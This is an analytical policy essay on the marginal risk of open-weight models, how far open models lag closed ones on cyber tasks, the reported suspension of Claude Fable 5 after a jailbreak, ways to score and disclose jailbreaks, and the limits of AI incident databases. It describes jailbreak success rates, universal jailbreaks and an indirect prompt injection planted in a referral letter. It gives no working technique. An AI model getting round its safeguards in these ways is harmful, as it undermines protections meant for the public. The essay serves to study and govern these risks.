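When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research, they found too little evidence to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also argue that researchers disagreed partly because they had studied different steps under different assumptions. Active Site's laboratory trial later provided evidence for the second and fourth steps. Although the trial used closed models, they ran without safety filters, so the results are more relevant to open-weight models than they would otherwise be.

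### The choice of baseline

Kapoor and colleagues allow two kinds of baseline, closed models and pre-existing technologies, and the choice between them can determine the result. Suppose the gang steals 60 passwords a month with the new open-weight model. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| What the gang would use instead | Passwords stolen a month | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
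| A search engine and its own writing | 10 | 50 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 40 | 20 |
| Last year's open-weight model | 50 | 10 |
| A closed model without safeguards | 70 | −10 |

A defender of the release could choose the last row, and an opponent could choose the first. Official tests often resemble the last row, because testers switch off the safeguards on closed models to measure their full ability. This works well for comparing capabilities but poorly for estimating marginal risk, since few criminals can get a leading closed model without its safeguards. An open model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a more capable closed model.

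A regulator can settle some of this dispute by asking which decision the estimate is for. Blocking one release would prevent 10 thefts a month, because the gang would fall back on its next-best tool, last year's open-weight model. A rule against all such releases would prevent 20, because last year's model would not have been available either and the gang would have had to use a closed model with safeguards. American restrictions would not remove the models that Chinese developers publish, so they would prevent fewer thefts than an international agreement would.

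Judging each release separately also creates a loophole. Suppose the regulator permits any model that adds less than 15% to the thefts, and ten successive models each add 10%. Every model passes, but the thefts end up 2.6 times as high as at the start (1.1^10). A second limit, on the total increase since a fixed date, would catch this. But that total would also include increases caused by closed models or better-organised gangs, and blocking the tenth model would only undo that model's share. Crossing the second limit is therefore a better reason to review the policy on all such models, or to spend more on defence, than to blame the latest developer.

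Risk assessments still need a baseline. Search engines, translation programs and word processors all help people write phishing emails, so a regulator who counted only that help would have to call every general-purpose tool dangerous. But Martin Casado's call to wait for findings on marginal risk does not follow from the framework. The framework is a way to measure that risk, and it does not settle what a government should do while the measurements are missing.

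### How far open models lag

NTIA wanted officials to track how far open models lag behind closed ones, and by 2026 several groups were doing so with different tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers computer attacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, while CAISI uses its own set of tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a cyber version of Epoch's index in October.

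| Measured by | Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Best one available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Practice attack in 32 steps | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
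| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It got about as far on the practice network as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

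For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, but it rises to six if the open model must have the higher score. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from five months earlier. But the uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two could count as level under a rule that allows for uncertainty.

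UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills was between 6 and 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed, whereas Epoch found that their general lag had grown slightly from an earlier average of three months. Both could be right, since the groups measured different skills over different periods. Epoch warns that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

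A single model can lag behind closed models by different amounts on different tests. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due out in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It completed 17 of an attack's 32 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. It also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which closed models had first done only three months before. On a test of building attacks on software flaws in the Chrome browser, it gained the ability to run its own commands on the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

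Under the threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed, that one complete attack would have required the developer to strengthen its safeguards. Stronger safeguards might have little effect on an open-weight model. CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist attack on the developer's own service.

### What the lag is good for

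The lag between closed and open-weight models is most useful as an estimate of how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill today, a regulator can warn hospitals that an open-weight model may have it in four to seven months. This estimate is rough, and UK AISI cautions that its results cannot be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

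Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of two of the newest American models. By that early result, there was no lag. But Barry's index puts the lag at six to seven months. Counted back from August, that lag would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

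Anthropic's researchers reached a more alarming conclusion. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks on software by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own cautious release was justified, but other evidence supports its conclusion about the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. These findings are compatible with Barry's estimate if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often.

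How much harm will follow depends on how large the newly available skill is, who wants to use it and whether defenders have used the intervening months, so the number of months does not measure it. Price also matters. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt on its practice network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A gang could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, although repetition would not help with a step the model cannot do.

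Defenders can use cheap open models too. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and The Next Web reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, one of the researchers behind the work on risk modelling, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Regulators need the same kind of evidence for the marginal benefit to defenders as for the marginal risk. If they measured only one, they could overestimate or underestimate the net risk.

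### Waiting when release is permanent

UK AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it. Delaying release can therefore be worth much more for an open model than for a closed one, even if the two are equally dangerous.

Suppose a model is worth £10 million a month to its users and has a 2% chance of causing £2 billion of harm over its lifetime. Two weeks of testing would cost £5 million in delayed benefits and detect half of the dangerous cases in time to prevent the harm.

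- If the weights are open, nobody can stop the harm later, so testing saves 2% × 50% × £2 billion = £20 million on average.
- If the model is closed and its developer would withdraw it after 5% of the harm had occurred, testing saves 2% × 50% × £100 million = £1 million.

The delay is worth four times its cost for the open model but only a fifth of its cost for the closed one. The £20 million benefit of delaying the open model would fall towards zero if a rival published an equally capable model during the same fortnight.

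*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. The delay reduced the risk, rather than just postponing it, only if Z.ai would have kept the weights private after a bad result or if the partners used the time to repair their own systems.

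NTIA's monitoring plan is also limited because releases are permanent. If officials find that a published model is dangerous, they can restrict only later ones, so they need to learn as much as possible from closed models, which usually gain new abilities first. Four to seven months' warning is too short to draft a law. It mainly helps a government that has already decided which test results would lead to which restrictions, and even that government could restrict only the developers it can regulate.

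## The suspension of Claude Fable 5: describing weaknesses in model safeguards

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released the closed model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model, after officials learned of a way around its safeguards. The department lifted the controls 18 days later. The government had no agreed rule linking test results to restrictions, and the AI industry had no standard way to describe such a weakness. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious it was.

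### The order and the return

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic, can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers that filter both requests and answers. A jailbreak is a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

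The directive covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the directive was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

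Accounts of what led to the order differ in emphasis. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly found jailbreaks, and that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and withdraw the model. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, from the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение, cites Politico in reporting that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected a demand for a recall. These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic may have refused the recall because it had seen too little evidence.

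The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had made security commitments, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists them. The company will give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, contribute staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. It had already trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour.

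### What the public could check

According to Anthropic's published summary of Amazon's report, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how a flaw could be exploited. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All the models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could produce the same demonstration.

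If these results hold, the outputs in the report added almost nothing to what attackers already had. But they provide little evidence about whether the technique also worked on harder requests, where Fable 5's underlying model is better than its rivals. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it did not publish the tests behind that claim.

Anthropic's description also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only the discovery of known, minor flaws. It first mentioned the exploit code on 30 June, when it called the reported behaviour routine defensive work. Yet after the model's return, Anthropic published a list of restricted uses that places exploit development under "high-risk dual use", a category the classifiers are supposed to block. Demonstration code that any model can write may not deserve that label, but outsiders cannot judge without seeing the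 code.

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's technical assessment appears to be public. CAISI, the American testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public therefore heard a detailed technical case only from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted.

### How engineers record a software flaw

Security engineers have a well-established way to describe ordinary software flaws. In December 2021 they had to repair Log4Shell, a flaw in a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Its identifier, CVE-2021-44228, made clear which flaw people were discussing. Hospital staff could check a list of affected versions to see whether their systems were exposed, then confirm this with a reproducible test. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity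 scale, and administrators could remove it by installing a patched version. The first patch was incomplete, so engineers gave the remaining flaw its own identifier and fixed it in a later version.

An official can use such a record without knowing Java. A health ministry, for example, can ask how many hospitals still run an affected version and set a deadline for updating it.

### Why a model's weakness does not fit the same form

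NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides terms for part of the description. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, when in the system's life cycle the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or, with a generative model, misuse it. Amazon's finding concerned misuse by a user who types requests directly. The instruction hidden in the hospital's referral letter is an indirect attack, because the attacker plants text that the agent reads later. This distinction helps a regulator decide who should fix the weakness. A hospital can limit what its agent may do after reading a letter, but only Anthropic can change Fable 5's classifiers.

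The taxonomy does not cover how often an attack works, which matters more for a model than for most software. A flaw in a given version of a program usually behaves the same way every time, but a model may refuse a request and then answer it on the next attempt or after a small change in wording, as Kumari points out in *Explained*. A reproducible test therefore has to report both the number of attempts and the number that succeeded, and one failed attempt to repeat a finding does not refute it.

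Nobody can list all of a model's weaknesses, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. CNAS explains that a model learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests from examples, and that no model draws it perfectly. A developer can block every jailbreak it knows of and still not know how many remain.

A jailbreak may also carry over to other companies' models. 0DIN, a programme that collects reports of AI weaknesses, allows for this in its severity score. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the formula is

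score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects for which the technique can be adapted, and F the quality of the results. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works for two of three subjects and has 80% quality scores 6.95. If it affected only one vendor and two models, it would score 5.2. Anthropic's retests addressed a different question, namely whether weaker models could produce the same output. They do not establish whether Amazon's technique would defeat another company's safeguards.

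Fixes for safeguard weaknesses are often partial. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If as many as 1% of attempts got through, each independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. Software patches can have side effects too, but engineers rarely have to choose how many legitimate users to turn away.

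Even "affected versions" is hard to fill in. Anthropic replaced the classifier in June but kept the name Fable 5, so two people using "Fable 5" a month apart could have had different safeguards. It adjusted its safety interventions again when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It has since released Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). A useful record needs the date and version of the safeguards as well as the name of the model.

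### Measures that do not require looking inside

An official who cannot inspect a model's weights can still ask how often its safeguards fail against an attacker with a set number of attempts, or a set amount of time or money. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that safeguards against chemical misuse fail on a single attempt at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed 59% of the time against Neon and 19% against Astra. But an attacker may learn from each failure, or the same filter may catch every variation, so regulators should ask for failure rates measured at several of these limits. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker's results show chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

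Another measure is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. UK AISI gives specialists access to a model and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. CNAS reports that in April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

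Red-teaming times depend on the attackers as well as the safeguards. UK AISI developed a much stronger attack method in February 2026, so six hours in April may represent better protection than seven hours did before.

The definition of "universal" also matters. Citing the document Anthropic published with Fable 5, CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if UK AISI's technique worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. But an official who saw only Anthropic's statement might have thought the testers had found very little.

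The nonprofit FAR.AI measures jailbreaking effort in money. It calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models.

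| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Against Grok, about 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert-guided ones produced a universal jailbreak, so a test by unskilled attackers could greatly understate the danger. A result of no successes in 1,500 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to 0.2% for attacks of this kind. FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques and describes its standard as a minimum. UK AISI's progress against Fable 5 shows that skilled attackers can do better than such techniques.

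An official should also ask which harms the safeguards cover, because a single average failure rate would not reveal gaps in coverage. Anthropic lists ransomware, sabotage of power and water systems, and data theft among the uses that Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block. Fraud and scams without malware are outside their scope, though other classifiers may catch some of them. This gap matters to a finance ministry because Anterola and colleagues estimated that phishing and other low-skill crimes accounted for most of the harm.

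Attackers can use a jailbreak until the developer notices and repairs it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A developer that detects repeated attempts and closes the account within minutes can tolerate safeguards that fail more often than a developer that doesn't monitor for them can.

The last measure is the consequence of a failure. Kumari summarises Microsoft's advice as judging an incident by its effects, such as unauthorised access, and not by the technique alone. If a jailbreak defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards, the user would have something close to Mythos 5. The same failure in a much weaker model might produce only poor hacking instructions. This is the best argument for treating Fable 5 more strictly than its competitors, even though its safeguards were stronger than most.

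### Turning the measures into a score

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks with levels from 0 to 4. It adds scores for how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Anthropic may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the scoring stops and the technique is rated level 0.

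The baseline for judging a jailbreak's severity changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be level 0. A severity score for a model therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

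The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped found, released a similar scheme in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scheme scores each of four factors from 0 to 3, and the gain over existing tools sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

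If Anthropic's retests are right, the finding that led to Fable 5's suspension would be level 0 on Anthropic's scale. That would vindicate the company, but Anthropic also chose the scale and ran the tests. The rating depends largely on the measured gain over existing tools, so someone other than the developer should measure it. CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, in which officials would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry.

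### A record for the Fable 5 finding

The following record applies these measures to Amazon's finding, using published information. The identifier is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | FABLE5-2026-01 |
| System affected | Claude Fable 5, with the safeguards in place from 9 June 2026 |
| Type of attack | Misuse by a user through direct requests |
| Harm covered | Cyber: identifying software flaws and, in one case, showing how to exploit one |
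| Reproducible test | In Amazon's report; unpublished |
| Success rate before repair | Unpublished |
| Effort needed to find it | Unpublished |
| Breadth | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
| Carry-over to other models' safeguards | Unknown |
| Same output from weaker models | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Time to detect | At most three days after release |
| Repair | New classifier, at most 18 days after the order; blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
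| Side effects of repair | More harmless coding requests blocked |
| Independent check | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards; results unpublished |
| Consequence if it fails | No gain over existing tools, according to Anthropic; government's view unpublished |
| Severity | Level 0 on Anthropic's draft scale, if its retests are right |

The government or Amazon could have published the success rate, the effort required and the results on other models without revealing the technique. These details would have helped the public judge whether a shutdown was proportionate.

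### Who may look for weaknesses

A record like this depends on someone finding the weakness and being willing to report it. Amazon is an Anthropic partner that sells access to its models, and Amazon's security team could take its finding to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026). Independent researchers usually have no such connections. Developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a breach and could lose their account or be sued.

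*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would submit standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a broad range of flaws, and would promise not to take legal action against people who follow those rules. A shared system would send each report to every company that might be affected, because a jailbreak for one model can also work on others.

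Clear rules reduce the risk that criminals will pose as researchers, an objection developers could raise. A developer can require people to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, avoid other users' data and report promptly. Protection for people who follow these rules would not cover someone who used a jailbreak to attack a company. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter ransomware gangs, so at present it mostly discourages people who would report what they find.

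According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is a partial exception. It accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement, allows publication once the timing is coordinated, and lets researchers alert other companies. But it does not pay for reports and covers only cyber jailbreaks, so someone who found a way to extract advice on biological weapons could not report it through the programme.

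Publishing a complete description of a working jailbreak gives every reader the means to use it. In ordinary software, researchers commonly wait for a patch and then publish the details. This works less well for AI, because the patch may be partial and another company's model may still be exposed. Waiting also doesn't help users who keep an old copy of an open-weight model. But if everything is withheld, customers cannot protect themselves, other developers may repeat the mistake, and nobody outside the company can check whether a repair works. It therefore makes sense to publish protective measures early and share the technique only with affected developers and independent testers.

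### Whether a secret finding can justify a public order

Secrecy can be legitimate in an emergency. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak that gave anyone Mythos 5's abilities, publishing it before it was fixed would have been reckless, and so would leaving the model available while officials wrote a detailed public case. A government therefore needs some power to act on evidence it cannot yet disclose.

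The need to keep a jailbreak technique secret does not explain why the order gave Anthropic no specific details. The developer has to understand a weakness to repair it, and is best placed to point out a mistake in the evidence. The government could have shared the full evidence with Anthropic in confidence and told the public how broad and reliable the jailbreak was.

The order also matched the known finding poorly. It barred foreign nationals, although a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the wider shutdown happened only because Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from other users. The order also covered Mythos 5, even though a way around Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to cut off vetted partners who already had a model with fewer safeguards. Suspending Mythos 5 hurt defenders, since by InfoQ's count Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of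 them of high or critical severity. Officials may have had further evidence that explains these choices, but nobody can assess the choices using evidence that has not been disclosed.

The US government had milder options than suspension. CNAS describes a range of responses, from fixing the jailbreak to checking users' identity to ending public access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an interest in saying so, but UK AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 two months earlier had led to no known export control. The government could argue that Fable 5's greater underlying ability justified treating it differently, but it would then need to show that the jailbreak gave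 access to that ability.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. A time limit could reconcile that transparency with secrecy. A law could let officials suspend a model for seven days on an undisclosed finding, provided that they give the developer the evidence at once and an independent laboratory tries to reproduce the finding. To extend the suspension, officials would have to publish a record like the one above, withholding only the technique. Some dangerous jailbreaks would take longer than a week to confirm, so a judge who had seen the full evidence could grant more time.

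## Public databases of AI incidents: what the counts can show

Incident databases cover harm that AI systems caused, or nearly caused, once people were using them, whereas Amazon's finding about Fable 5 concerned harm that might have happened. Regulators have few other sources of such evidence, because the laws that make companies report AI incidents are new and narrow, and authorities rarely have to publish the reports they receive. The public databases rely mainly on the press. They are good evidence of how AI systems cause harm, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

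### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Anyone can submit a source, usually a news article, and an editor decides whether it describes a new event or belongs with an existing record. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a new record needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, adequate evidence and a causal role for the AI. To judge that role, editors ask whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the system. They don't rule on whether an allegation is true, so a record can rest on a lawsuit that no court has decided.

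The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and mostly automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or neither, first from a summary and then from the articles. If the articles point to different labels, the monitor uses the most common one. Another model writes the title and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles claim.

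AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a repository whose curators select and describe entries by hand. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and includes automated systems that may not count as AI. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause, type of harm and severity, and collects no events of its own. Any event the database missed is therefore missing from the tracker too, so agreement between the two gives regulators no independent confirmation.

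### One foiled scam under four sets of rules

Atherton and McGregor give the example of a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee steps in just as the victim is about to transfer money. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) collects the main databases' definitions, which differ on how to classify this event.

| Database | What counts as an incident | The foiled scam |
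|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Incident, as a near harm |
| OECD monitor | An event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm; if it plausibly could have, the event is a hazard | Hazard, unless the shock harmed the victim's health |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and causes or could cause harm | Probably an incident, if the press reports it and a curator considers it an emergency |
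| MIT tracker | Whatever the AI Incident Database has recorded | Incident |

If the victim had lost the money, all four would probably count the scam as an incident. The AI Incident Database's editors would usually leave it out if the voice-cloning service had blocked the criminals' request, because a built-in safeguard would have worked as designed.

How a database collects events can affect its count more than how it defines an incident. The OECD defines incidents more narrowly than the AI Incident Database does, excluding near harms, yet its monitor held 9,218 incidents in mid-2026, over six times as many. The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, so quoting the combined total of 14,530 as the number of incidents would overstate it by 58%.

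### Why careful coders disagree

Databases sort their records using taxonomies, which are sets of categories. Some classify incidents by cause. MIT's causal taxonomy covers whether a person or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after release. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, what technology it used, and what technical fault occurred. Coders mark each answer as known or potential.

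Other taxonomies classify the harm. A framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. MIT's domain taxonomy has seven areas and 24 subdivisions.

Two careful people could label the voice scam differently under either family. One could attribute it to a human acting intentionally, because a person started it, and the other to the AI, because it made the call convincing. They could also record the harm as a financial loss that never happened, the victim's distress or the misuse of another person's voice. News reports may not name the cloning tool, so a coder looking for a technical fault might have to guess.

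Sidhu and colleagues argue that having several taxonomies can be useful because they help answer different questions. I agree when the aim is to understand an event, but totals by category can then change with the choice of taxonomy. A language model can apply the same rules to every record, which makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show that they are correct.

### Rising counts and constant danger

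The AI Incident Database had over 750 incidents in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It had 1,200 in October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026, so editors added roughly 30 to 35 a month in both periods. This steady rate may reflect how many records volunteers and editors can handle. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) charts rising monthly counts in the OECD monitor. That rise may partly reflect a change in method, since the OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and then had to relabel its older records.

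The OECD also studies which subjects the media cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its records into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and finds that some themes' shares of coverage are rising, some are falling and others fluctuate. A theme's share can fall even as its number of events grows. If privacy accounted for 20 of 100 events one year and 30 of 200 the next, its share would fall from 20% to 15% although the number of privacy events had risen by half.

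Even a correct count of reports would not be a rate. It combines three quantities:

reports = uses × harm per use × share reported

Suppose hospitals across a country use the AI agent that reads letters and updates drug records. The table gives invented figures for one year and for three possible versions of the next year.

| | Letters read | Harms per million letters | Actual harms | Share reported | Reports |
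|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Next year, equally safe | 150 million | 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Next year, safer | 300 million | 1 | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Next year, more dangerous | 100 million | 6 | 600 | 5% | 30 |

Reports triple from 10 to 30 in every version of this example. In the version where the agent is as safe as before, it reads 50% more letters and journalists become twice as likely to cover a failure (1.5 × 2 = 3). A regulator who saw only the 30 reports could not tell whether the agent should be recalled or had become safer.

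### What the press misses and what it repeats

Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that a harm must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI contributed, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within its scope. If half of the remaining harms passed each of the first five steps, only about 3% would reach the last.

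Some harms are much more likely than others to reach a public database. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can spread worldwide in a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, nobody can afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern. The hospital's agent could also cause harm that goes unnoticed, if it lowered a dose slightly and the doctor blamed the patient's slow recovery on the illness.

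The AI Incident Database's analysis of its own sources describes news as central to incident reporting but imperfect. Just 123 named contributors sent 84% of the 5,866 submissions. Some use translation tools to find events in other languages, but most submit articles they happen to read.

Heavy news coverage can cause one event to be counted more than once. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles may be entered as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit filed a year after a death could therefore be counted as a second event. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, four individual cases remained.

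### Attempts to correct the counts

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on press-based records, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to February 2025. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relationship. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

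Abraham and colleagues also defined six phases for a type of harm, borrowing from the study of epidemics. The phases run from no evidence that the harm has occurred, through rapid growth, to rare and under control. They assigned a phase to each month using each source separately. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Differences in scope may explain part of the mismatch, because this comparison still included Tesla's human-supervised cars and crashes outside California, which the researchers excluded only later. But a regulator who used the database alone would have misjudged the phase in most months.

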